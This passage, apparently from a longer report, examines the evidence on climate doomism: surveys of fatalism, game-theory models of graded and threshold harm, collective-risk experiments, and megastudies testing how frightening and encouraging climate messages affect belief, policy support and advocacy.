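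An analysis of YouTube by the Center for Countering Digital Hate has the same problem. It found that "new denial" made up 70% of American denialist content in 2023, according to *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026). This category includes claims that solutions will fail, but also claims that warming is harmless, which is the opposite of doomism.

*Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025), which classifies climate stories, keeps these messages apart. It lists "The collapse is imminent" as a story that has activists as its heroes and calls people to civil disobedience. This story has mostly come from people trying to shut oil companies down. Another story, "Climate solutions won't work", casts policies and green technology as villains and discourages action. It overlaps with the futility claim and is obviously useful to an oil company.

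Bendell's claims about money have a similar weakness. He argues that technology companies and the renewable energy industry promote optimism because radical change would threaten them, and notes that Google supported a Futerra event with the slogan "answers only". Google's support shows that it liked the message, but not that the message was false or that Futerra believed it because of the money.

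### Are doomers numerous, and do they act less?

Survey researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have asked Americans whether "it's already too late to do anything about global warming", which is close to the futility claim. In December 2022, 14% agreed (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2023, *Climate Change in the American Mind*). In May 2025, 16% agreed and 60% disagreed (George Mason University, *Climate Change in the American Mind*). The two-point rise is within the margin of error, and only 3% agreed strongly in each survey.

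YouGov also asked Americans its weaker question, whether it was too late to avoid the worst effects. In December 2025, 9% said it was, down from 12% in an earlier YouGov poll. These American figures don't show the "alarming rise" in doomism that Stuart describes. Gottlieb's view that doomers are not a serious obstacle doesn't follow from the figures either, because 16% of American adults is still roughly 40 million people.

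Other questions produce larger numbers, but they measure different things. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University found that 40% of Americans felt at least moderately hopeless about global warming in November 2025, up six points since the spring. In YouGov's December poll, *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally*, a quarter thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction. Only 9% said it was too late to avoid the worst effects, so most of that quarter must have expected extinction without thinking it was already unavoidable.

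The best evidence that doomers do less comes from two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 nations. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, found that people who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. This supports Mann's view, but such surveys cannot easily show whether the belief or the inaction came first. Despair may stop people from acting, or people may say that nothing can be done because they would rather not pay.

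Bendell (2023), in *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work*, objects that psychologists too often study people as consumers rather than as citizens. "Moodsplainers" is his word for people who tell others how they should feel about the climate. He cites Extinction Rebellion, whose founders expected catastrophe and still built a mass protest movement. This example refutes the idea that grim expectations always make people give up, but it isn't evidence about those who heard the same forecasts and stayed at home.

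The two findings are also compatible. Mayer and Smith asked about a belief that climate change cannot be stopped, while Extinction Rebellion told people that catastrophe was coming and that they should rebel to limit it. Telling people that a threat is severe and that they can act on it may affect them quite differently from telling them that nothing can be done. Neither finding measures how many active campaigners the climate movement has lost to doomism, which is the evidence Mann most needs to support his accusation.

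### Whether a statement is true and what it does

Much of this dispute confuses whether a gloomy statement is true with whether hearing it makes people give up. Stuart rejects doomism because the science does not support it and because the despair it produces undermines action, but only the first is a reason to think it false. Bendell makes this point about scientists generally, saying he has seen private messages in which leading climate scientists urged activists not to suggest that catastrophic impacts were inevitable, because this might weaken commitment. If that was their main reason, they were judging a factual claim by its likely effect. The same applies to Bendell's side, since Extinction Rebellion's success does not make collapse any more likely.

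In April 2022 more than 1,000 researchers joined protests under the name Scientist Rebellion, with the slogan "1.5 is dead, climate revolution now!" Alaina Wood, a sustainability scientist who makes climate videos, soon saw hundreds of posts from young people who thought the world might end in as little as eight years. Inside Climate News reported that she agreed with the group's message but wanted to prevent such misunderstandings. The slogan's claim about 1.5°C was close to the evidence at the time, when researchers gave the world a 6 to 10% chance of staying below that level. The young people were frightened by a different claim, that the world might soon end, which was false. Campaigners could correct it by explaining what happens beyond 1.5°C of warming, without pretending that the target was likely to be met.

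Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist who took part in the protests, said he did not consider someone a doomer if they were working around the clock for "the coolest possible future". That is a better test than how frightening a person's forecast sounds, because it directly addresses whether they believe action is futile.

The reaction to Gates involved the same confusion. Scientists who called the doomsday view he criticised a straw man were disputing the accuracy of his account. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben objected to its effect, writing in *Climate Gates* that Gates was wrong to publish because Trump's response was entirely predictable. McKibben may be right about that, but Trump's response has no bearing on whether warming will destroy civilisation.

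The questions are harder to separate when a forecast depends on what people will do. Hansen's statement that 1.5°C was dead was partly a prediction about governments, and if enough people give up because they believe such a prediction, they help make it come true. Bendell dismisses the worry about self-fulfilling prophecies as a way to blame realists for being right. Such prophecies are a real possibility, but only if the belief reduces effort among enough people, or among people with enough power, to change the outcome. A minister who privately considers a target lost could do more damage to it than thousands of voters who have given up, and polls of the public cannot measure the minister's effect.

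## Why the value of effort depends on the shape of the harm

Someone who expects to miss a goal may still have good reason to work towards it, if getting part of the way is worth something. This is the reasoning behind the climate slogan "Every fraction of a degree matters." When only complete success counts, the case for effort depends on how much that effort changes the odds of success, and often on what other people do.

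### Graded harm

Suppose, for illustration, that damage grows with the square of warming, a curve similar to ones economists have often used. Damage is 9 units at 3°C of warming and 8.41 at 2.9°C, so preventing that tenth of a degree avoids 0.59 units. In a world heading for 1.6°C, preventing a tenth of a degree reduces damage from 2.56 units to 2.25, avoiding only 0.31. On this curve, people who become more pessimistic about warming have more reason to cut emissions, because each tenth of a degree they prevent avoids more damage.

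This works because damage rises faster as the world warms. If damage rose in a straight line, preventing a tenth of a degree of warming would be worth the same however hot the world already was. If damage levelled off, a grimmer forecast would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Some kinds of damage do level off, since further warming cannot kill a coral reef that is already dead. But a doomist who calls all further effort futile would have to show that every kind of damage had levelled off, including lost harvests, melting ice sheets and deaths from heat.

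The harm from warming depends on how long it lasts as well as how high temperatures rise. Positive News' *We're likely to breach 1.5C* explained that 1.6°C of warming is less dangerous than 1.7°C, and that a short period above 1.5°C does less damage than decades above it.

Preventing a tenth of a degree of warming takes a very large cut in emissions. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reported UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at current levels add about 0.1°C to peak warming. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief, so a tenth of a degree corresponds to roughly 290 billion tonnes. A campaign that prevented a million tonnes of emissions would reduce warming by about 0.0000003°C.

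When harm increases gradually with emissions, preventing a tonne of emissions does about the same small amount of good whether or not anyone else prevents one. The activist Killjoy (2026), in *Beyond Climate Optimism, Beyond Climate Pessimism*, argues that flying less or eating less meat only matters when it happens at scale. She is right that no one person's choices will visibly change the climate, but they can still prevent a little harm.

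The arithmetic also leaves out how much effort each gain takes. If a forecast is grim because governments are refusing to act, avoiding each tenth of a degree of warming may be worth more but also be harder.

### Threshold harm

For a threshold harm such as human extinction, the value of effort is how much it raises the probability of success, multiplied by the stakes. If 10,000 people live behind a sea wall that will either hold or fail, and failure would kill them all, work that raises its chance of holding from 50% to 51% saves 100 lives on average.

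How much an effort raises the chance of success may depend on how high that chance already is. A common assumption is that the probability of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat when success is very unlikely, steepest at even odds and nearly flat again when success is almost certain. If *x* is the amount of effort, the probability of success is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.0475 when *p* is 0.05 and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. A small effort therefore raises the probability about a fifth as much at a 5% chance of success as at even odds, and about 1/250 as much at a chance of one in a thousand.

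The assumption behind these numbers is that a given effort always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Doubling even odds raises the chance of success by about 17 percentage points, but doubling odds of 1 to 999 raises it by only a tenth of a point.

The curve is symmetrical, so effort achieves as little at a 95% chance of success as at 5%. A person whose estimate falls from 95% to 50% has more reason to help than before, and loses that reason only if the estimate keeps falling. When a harm has a threshold, complacency can be reasonable if success is very likely, and despair can be reasonable if it is very unlikely.

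The slope never reaches zero, and very large stakes can make up for a very small slope. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. This argument needs care, because nobody can measure a change of one in a million, and with large enough stakes it could justify almost any project. Someone working for such a small change might also do more good working on something else.

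Real problems need not follow a logistic curve. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be harmless or fatal, and nothing anyone does can change which. The chance of survival is 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest, but effort achieves nothing. Or suppose success takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, equally likely to be anything between a minimum and a maximum. Work below the minimum adds nothing, but within the range each further unit raises the chance of success by the same amount, so effort is worth as much when that chance is 5% as when it is 50%.

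The value of effort therefore depends on why the chance of success is low, as well as how low it is. A person who puts the chance at 5% could do so because little work has been done so far, because the problem may be insoluble, or because they expect others not to help.

### Despair that fulfils itself

Expectations about what others will do can alone decide whether a campaign succeeds. Suppose joining takes 1 unit of effort and brings the person who joins a benefit worth 5 units if enough others join too. If *q* is the chance that enough others will, the average net benefit of joining is 5*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* is above 20%. If everyone puts the chance at 10%, nobody joins and the campaign fails, whereas if everyone puts it at 60%, everyone joins and it succeeds. In both cases people turn out to have been right to act as they did, although the effort and the benefit were the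 same.

This is the strongest argument for worrying about gloomy talk, but it is limited. In this example, gloomy talk changes everyone's decision if it lowers their estimates from 25% to 15%, but nobody's if it lowers them from 90% to 60%. It also has this effect only by changing beliefs about other people, so reassurance about the physical danger would not help.

Free-riding makes it harder to get people to take part. In the example, only participants receive the reward, but everyone would benefit from a stable climate, including those who did nothing for it. A selfish person then gains from joining only if their own participation decides the result, so the chance of that, rather than the chance of success, has to exceed 20%. Suppose a campaign needs 50 of 100 people and each of the other 99 tosses a coin to decide whether to join. The chance that exactly 49 of them join, leaving the campaign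 one person short, is about 8%, so a selfish person stays at home even though the campaign has roughly even odds of success.

People who care about others can reach the opposite conclusion. If success is worth 5 to each of the 100 people, an 8% chance of deciding the result is worth 40 in total, far more than the 1 they lose by joining. So someone may stay at home out of selfishness and call it realism, or join without any optimism.

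Governments can also change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled. A country that refused to join still benefited from other countries' restraint but lost that trade, so joining became worthwhile once enough others had joined.

### What happens in experiments

Economists and biologists have tested these ideas by giving groups of people real money to lose. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the students kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of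 the game.

Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50% and none when it was 10%. Students had little reason to try at 10%, because a student who gave nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for a student who paid a fair share. At 90%, a student in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly.

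The students gave more when a loss was more likely, but the 90% was the chance of a loss if the group failed, not the chance that it would fail. Forecasting a high chance of loss if the group fails gives people a reason to contribute, while forecasting that the group will fail may take that reason away. Climate forecasts often combine the two kinds of prediction.

In Milinski's game, everyone knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know it. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, without telling them that the game was about the climate. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150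 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

In a second version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel chose it after everyone had bought. Two more versions repeated the first two with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and in each of the other two a single player broke a pledge. When players did not know the threshold, all 20 groups failed. On average, those groups proposed to buy about 167 chips but bought fewer than 80, and 16 of them bought too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

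The collapse happened because a chip cost its buyer more than it returned to them. Once a group had bought 100 chips, each further chip cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to every player. With the ordinary €0.05, someone who paid €1 for a chip got €0.20 back, while the group as a whole got €2. A known threshold removes this conflict, because a player who falls short may bring the loss on everyone, including themselves. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013), the same logic holds for treaties, provided the benefits of avoiding catastrophe are high relative to the costs.

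This complicates the message that every fraction of a degree matters. When each bit of effort helps a little, a group always has a reason to do more, but each member can leave the next bit to somebody else. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) analyses these games mathematically and finds that the shape of the curve linking contributions to risk can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

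A newer experiment found a smaller effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Western Australia play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, with proposals and pledges added. Groups that knew they needed $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Groups told only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, though they still contributed $101 on average, against $119 for those who knew. Their range began at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players got no protection from their first 100 chips. That probably explains much of the gap between the 42% chance in this experiment and the 0% chance in theirs.

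Hurlstone and colleagues also warned some groups halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132. These groups had a 61% chance of success, although with only ten groups in each version, the improvement could be due to luck. The players could have guaranteed success by paying $22 each, but only two of the ten groups paid that much, and most paid about $20 each. A warning with a wider range, $84 to $156, did not help.

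These experiments show how people respond to thresholds and to each other's selfishness, but they don't measure despair. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* comes closer. In that experiment, cooperative players who could tell one another how they felt and what they expected were better able to keep investing after their group had fallen behind. Communication had no effect on committed free riders. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the people most at risk from discouragement are those who would otherwise have helped. But students playing for small sums differ greatly from governments, which can punish free riders and have to answer to voters.

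### How the 1.5°C target became a cliff edge

Governments have treated warming as though it had a threshold since the Copenhagen summit of 2009, when they agreed that it should stay below 2°C. A year later in Cancún they discussed 1.5°C instead, and in 2015 they put both numbers into the Paris Agreement. *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the lower number became the generally accepted goal after UN scientists found dramatic effects at 2°C but not at 1.5°C.

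That comparison showed that 1.5°C was better than 2°C, not that disaster would begin at 1.51°C. But a climate campaigner recalls in the essay *Notes from the other existential risk* that the target "turned into a cliff edge in a lot of people's heads". The science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures, with some of the resulting changes taking a decade and others thousands of years. Scholars sometimes simplified the science too. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a paper on a game like Milinski's, describes climate change as something people either succeed or fail in limiting to 1.5°C.

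Campaigners had good reasons to use a single number. According to the essay, the target focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to, and the experiments suggest that a clear threshold can make cooperation easier. But if people see the threshold as a cliff edge, they have no reason to keep trying once it has been crossed.

2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. This did not formally breach the Paris limit, because scientists assess that over a longer period, and sustained warming was still about 1.4°C in September 2026. But the campaigner remembers the movement on the defensive, explaining that it had not lost and hastily changing its message to "every fraction of a degree matters". The new message fit the science better, but after years of hearing 1.5°C described as a cliff, people could easily take it for an excuse.

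UN officials changed their language more slowly. In November 2025 UNEP expected the world to pass 1.5°C within a decade (*The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon*). In *Limiting Overshoot*, published on 2 September 2026, it said this would happen within the next few years. According to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*, this was the first time UNEP had called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above". She meant that temperatures would rise past 1.5°C, peak and then fall as countries stopped burning fossil fuels and removed carbon dioxide from the air.

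UNEP repeated the message in its emissions report that October. It wrote in the summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that going over 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk" and that each further fraction of a degree, and each further year, adds to the danger. In the best case UNEP now considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said "Overshoot is not surrender", according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026).

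Even in the best case, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. UNEP also now measures the shortfall against the new path, which may be honest but makes the shortfall look smaller. Countries' more ambitious pledges leave a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035 measured against the new path, compared with 25 billion against the old 1.5°C path.

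Scientists disagreed about how UNEP had handled the news. Andrew Weaver of the University of Victoria in Canada told Borenstein that 1.5°C was not "some magical climate cliff" and that he heard desperation but not resignation in the September report. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, thought UNEP had described the problem well but neglected the solution. In the institute's *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he complained that the report barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. Rob Jackson of Stanford University called overshoot and return the best hope, but said it was "absolutely not" likely.

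Hare's worry makes sense because the value of joining a campaign depends on how many others act. People who hear that a limit is gone, but hear little about what anyone will do next, have good reason to expect fewer others to act. Killjoy noticed that some people responded to the September report with anger that the UN had given up, some said that nothing could be done, and some trusted that its plan would work. She rejected all three responses, arguing that naive optimism and fatalism both let people avoid responsibility.

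## What frightening and encouraging messages do

Many psychologists who study how people react to warnings like UNEP's start from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Witte wanted to explain why the same health warning makes some people change their habits and others stop listening.

In Witte's model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm is and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become frightened and consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. If they doubt either one, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

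The model predicts different effects for the three claims that make up doomism. A severity claim makes the threat seem larger, which can lead to action or avoidance depending on how much power people already think they have. Futility is the claim that no action works, so a message that combines it with severity should produce the most avoidance. An inevitability claim could also lead to action or avoidance, because people who think a harm is inevitable may still believe they can limit it.

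Climate change fits the model less neatly than smoking does. A smoker who quits protects their own lungs, while someone who stops flying does very little good, mostly for other people. Climate researchers therefore often measure collective efficacy too. In Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), the psychologist Dominic Packer writes that frightening messages work well only if they increase people's sense of efficacy and ask for a one-time action, whereas climate change calls for lasting changes of habit.

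### An experiment in 63 countries

Two megastudies, very large experiments that test many messages against the same outcomes, have compared frightening messages with encouraging ones. In the larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 short exercises or, in the control group, a passage from *Great Expectations*. One encouraging exercise described protests that had changed climate policy, and another asked people to write a letter about their own efforts for a child to read in 2055. The one exercise meant to frighten people included a warning to readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas: "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

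Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a post on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight. About half of the participants finished all eight pages.

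The frightening message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other exercise did. The post was a tip about cutting food emissions by eating less meat and dairy, so fear made people more willing to pass on practical advice. But the message also appeared to reduce tree planting, and it reduced support for climate policy among people who had started with low or moderate belief in climate change.

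The other effects were small. Presenting climate change as a local and immediate threat raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Belief in the control group was already about 86, which left little room for improvement. The letter to a child raised policy support by 2.6 points. No exercise clearly increased tree planting.

Packer presented the experiment as a test of "doomerism". He wrote that if we are all doomed, he might as well buy a Hummer and lie on his couch on election day, and that this was "pretty much" what the experiment had found. Two of the researchers, Madalina Vlasceanu and Jay Van Bavel, wrote more carefully in Scientific American that doom messages can discourage individual action but also motivate people to spread the word. They added that individual actions "might seem futile" when the stakes are so large.

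The evidence for futility is weaker than either article suggests. About half of the exercises appeared to reduce planting, and at least three of those were not frightening: the letter to a child, a flyer inviting people to work with others in their country, and an exercise that corrected people's guesses about how many others in their country considered climate change an emergency. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. Members of the control group had to spend only ten seconds on Dickens, while some exercises took several minutes. Someone who has just written a hundred-word letter may have little patience left for rows of numbers, whatever they think about the climate.

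When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each exercise, some of the reductions remained, but five exercises now appeared to increase planting, including the one that corrected people's guesses, which had appeared to reduce it before the adjustment. The adjusted figures also need caution, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people spent on an exercise, and people who spend longer may also be more willing to do tedious work. The experiment therefore can't show whether people planted fewer trees because they were frightened or because they were tired. Vlasceanu and colleagues offer futility as only one of several possible explanations.

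Another study casts further doubt on the planting result. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that presenting climate change as a local and immediate threat made people more willing to exert effort for the climate. The same approach was among the exercises that appeared to reduce planting in the 63 countries.

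The exercise that corrected people's guesses is also relevant to Stuart's advice to tell doomists that more people support climate action than they realise. The exercise had no effect on participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policy or willingness to share the post. But most participants were not doomists, so Stuart's message might still help doomists.

### What moved Americans to campaign

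Mann worries that doomism keeps people out of politics, but planting a tree is a private act. The other megastudy, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), measured political action directly. It tested 17 exercises on 31,324 US residents, while a control group watched a video about tying knots. Participants could then join newsletters, sign a petition, write to their representative in government or donate to environmental groups. They also rated how firmly they would commit to other actions, such as joining a march. The researchers combined these answers into scores for public, political and financial advocacy, so a gain of 10 points means a higher average score, not that 10% more people became activists.

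The most consistently effective exercise combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of acting. Participants read that the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had helped to pass a major US climate law, and that by acting they could "boost your happiness and build deep connections with others". They were then asked to write about such experiences. The exercise raised public advocacy by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. In follow-up experiments, neither part worked as well alone as the two did together, though efficacy appeared to account for most of the effect.

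An exercise that paired threat with efficacy had less effect. It warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes, droughts and heat waves, said that children and the poor would suffer most, and then turned to solutions. This seems to count against Witte's model, which predicts that a large threat and a strong sense of efficacy together produce action. But the exercise also included an appeal to justice, and its efficacy part may have been less convincing than a story about a campaign that won. A fair test would hold the efficacy part constant and vary only the threat.

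Two of the other successful exercises contained a lot of bad news. One corrected people's misconceptions about what climate change would cost households, asked which of these problems would disrupt their own lives most, and told them that larger victories come from acting together. It did well on advocacy and raised commitments to fly less and eat less beef by 6 points, the largest gain on that measure. The other described the spoiling of America's "sacred natural monuments" and urged readers to fight "before it is too late". It raised financial advocacy by 6 points, also the largest gain on that measure, and did about as well as the efficacy exercise on the other kinds of advocacy. Readers of both learned that something valuable was under threat and that they could still protect it.

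Two popular approaches had no detectable effect on any kind of action: telling Americans about their country's responsibility for past emissions, and describing the jobs and cleaner air that climate policy would bring.

The results differed by party. Among Democrats, the efficacy exercise raised public advocacy by 9 points and political advocacy by 4. Most exercises had limited effects among Republicans. The exception was the appeal to keep America's nature pure, which raised their financial advocacy by 7 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11. Goldwert and colleagues point out that American conservatives tend to value purity and sanctity more than liberals do. Whether a message suits its audience's values may therefore matter more than whether it is cheerful.

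Commitments are a poor guide to behaviour. When asked to commit to climate marches, people in the control group gave an average rating of about 65 out of 100, but only 19% reported signing a petition that was in front of them. Goldwert and colleagues therefore looked separately at two actions. Participants could donate money that the researchers supplied, and 49% of the control group gave some of it. The appeal to purity increased the average donation most, by 7% of the maximum. Participants could also write a letter to their representative, which the researchers would deliver, and 41% of the control group did so. An exercise that presented protecting the climate as patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27%, equivalent to an increase from 41% to about 47%. The efficacy exercise did not have the largest effect on either measure.

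In another large experiment, reported in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, but none increased donations. The team had first tried to replicate three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. Goldwert and colleagues' exercises lasted four to five minutes and often required writing, which may explain why some did better, but a campaigner can rarely get that much of a stranger's attention.

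Nobody knows how long the effects of the successful exercises lasted. Goldwert and colleagues invited participants to a second survey two weeks later, but only 25% answered, and they were on average nine years younger than the original sample. The researchers found no differences between the control group and any other group, and attribute this to the small number of replies. But if the replies were spread evenly, each group had about 450 people, which should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the original 10 points. The effect had therefore probably shrunk, though the survey could easily have missed a smaller one that lasted.

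### Bad futures that people can still prevent

Mann himself helped to test frightening messages in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 7,624 US adults and another set of 17 exercises. People's intentions to act increased most when they imagined themselves living in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This exercise also made them more afraid and angrier, and made the risk seem greater. The letter to a child came a close second and increased both anger and hope.

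Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not reliably increase people's intentions to act, whether they pictured themselves in it or a fictional character. Information about how much each action would reduce emissions didn't either, even though it convinced people that those actions had more impact. Believing that an action works, then, isn't always enough to make someone want to do it. Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the exercise, so the results give little evidence of what people went on to do. But they show that a frightening picture of the future can motivate people when they are also told that the future is preventable. This is consistent with Mann's objection to doomism, because he objects to claims that the harm is beyond control.

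Deadlines are another kind of frightening message. In 2018 many news outlets said an IPCC report gave the world 12 years to act, and some of the scientists who wrote the report worried that this would make people despair. *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action* (Wells, 2021) describes an experiment by Patrice Kohl and colleagues at the University of Central Florida. More than 1,000 participants read an article presenting the deadline, an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, or no article.

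Readers of the deadline article saw climate change as more severe than people who had read nothing did. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together, and were more supportive of political action. Kohl found no sign that they had disengaged. Readers of the article that refuted the deadline also felt more able to act, but their support for political action was not clearly higher than that of people who had read nothing. This doesn't prove that the deadline article worked better, because the two articles could have had similar effects on support, with only one effect large enough to detect. The deadline was also still 12 years away, so the experiment can't show how people react once a deadline has passed, which is the problem campaigners now face with 1.5°C.

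Describing climate change as a cliff edge may not cause despair either, at least by itself. In *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), 1,542 Americans read a paragraph comparing climate change to a cliff edge or to a minefield, which grows more dangerous with every step. Only some versions described people as able to act. Both comparisons made a solution seem more feasible without making the problem seem less urgent, but only in those versions. Mann prefers the minefield because it describes the science better, but this study suggests that failing to mention people's ability to act does more harm than choosing the wrong metaphor.

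The study counted a response as doomist if it combined high urgency with low feasibility or a low sense of personal agency. This definition includes people who merely expect governments to fail and people who think only collective action can work, so it is broader than doomism.

In two survey experiments reported in *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) showed people in Spain alternative scenarios of the future climate. The scenarios had no significant effect on their support for publicly funded climate measures or their willingness to pay for them. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) have registered a larger trial of a similar idea, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, which will show some of 10,000 Americans projections of climate damage, and others the same projections alongside forecasts of economic and population growth. They predicted that the damage projections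 alone would increase support for moderate policies, such as a low carbon tax, but not for drastic ones, such as a ban on fossil fuels. Despite its title, the trial concerns how severe the damage will be, not whether it is too late to limit it.

### Experiments that tell people action is futile

The two megastudies tested alarm and encouragement, so they are only indirect evidence about doomism. The frightening message in the 63-country study was about how severe climate change is, and Goldwert and colleagues' exercises all gave people reasons to act. Neither study included a message that it was too late. A few smaller experiments test doomism more directly.

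In *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, researchers randomly gave participants either information suggesting that climate change was too difficult to solve or neutral information. Participants in the first group saw climate change as harder to solve and were more reluctant to act. The two groups did not differ detectably on the other climate attitudes measured, which makes it more likely that seeing the problem as too difficult caused the reluctance.

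Mayer and Smith's surveys left open whether the belief or the inaction comes first. The experiment shows that the belief can come first. The researchers also conclude that people do not use intractability to justify their inaction, but that doesn't follow, since a belief can discourage some people and serve others as an excuse.

Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, tested the narrower claim that individual actions are futile. They told some participants that actions such as using less water or turning down the heating made no meaningful difference, and told others that they did. In one experiment, people told their actions made no difference had weaker intentions to save energy. In another, people given the same message reported using more energy a week later.

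Salomon and colleagues propose a moral explanation. People tend to judge an action wrong when they think it hurts someone, so if they think leaving the heating on harms nobody, they see nothing wrong with it. In the data, people who read the futility message were less likely to treat saving energy as a moral matter, and this statistically accounted for the drop in intentions and behaviour. The theory adds to Witte's model the possibility that a person who learns that an action is useless may have no fear to control and simply stop feeling obliged to act. The evidence is limited because participants reported their own energy use, and the experiment that followed them for a week was one of the earlier, smaller ones.

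Telling people that their own choices make no difference is also not the same as telling them that nothing does. Killjoy says the first to recruit people to collective action. An exercise that Goldwert and colleagues list among their more successful ones made a similar argument. In a video, a scientist argued that the oil company BP had popularised the carbon footprint to shift blame onto ordinary people, and that anyone who wanted to change the system should organise. A message can therefore play down individual efforts and still increase advocacy if it offers people something else to do.

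Another approach is to warn people about messages of doom before they see them, which psychologists call inoculation. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, people who had been warned were considerably better at telling doom headlines from ordinary climate headlines, and they did not become more sceptical of climate news in general. On a simulated social media feed, they disliked and flagged doom headlines more often and shared them slightly less.

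The study is less convincing on whether doom headlines reduce action. People who found them more manipulative had somewhat weaker intentions to act, whether or not they had received the warning, and the researchers took this as a sign that the headlines may undermine action. But people who doubt climate change are likely both to find frightening headlines manipulative and to have little intention of acting, so prior attitudes could explain the correlation even if the headlines changed no one's intentions.

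In 2026 researchers also began to test whether fatalism about human nature is self-fulfilling. Writers often explain inaction on climate change by saying that evolution left people unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. *Wired to fail* describes an experiment that gives some participants a text making this argument and others a text about successful climate campaigns, then measures their fatalism, collective efficacy and support for policy. The evolutionary argument is about other people's failure to act rather than the physical climate, so if it discourages participants, that would support the idea that despair spreads through expectations about what others will do.

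None of these experiments completely isolates doomism. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same frightening forecast, tell one group that people can still limit the damage and another that nobody can, and record what participants did over the following weeks. One ethical obstacle is that telling people that nothing can limit climate change would deceive them, and Vlasceanu and colleagues decided not to deceive their participants.

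## Whether eco-anxiety leads to action

Experiments like these show the effects a few minutes of alarm can have. Many people have worried about the climate for years, and most of the evidence on whether such long-term worry makes them act comes from surveys.

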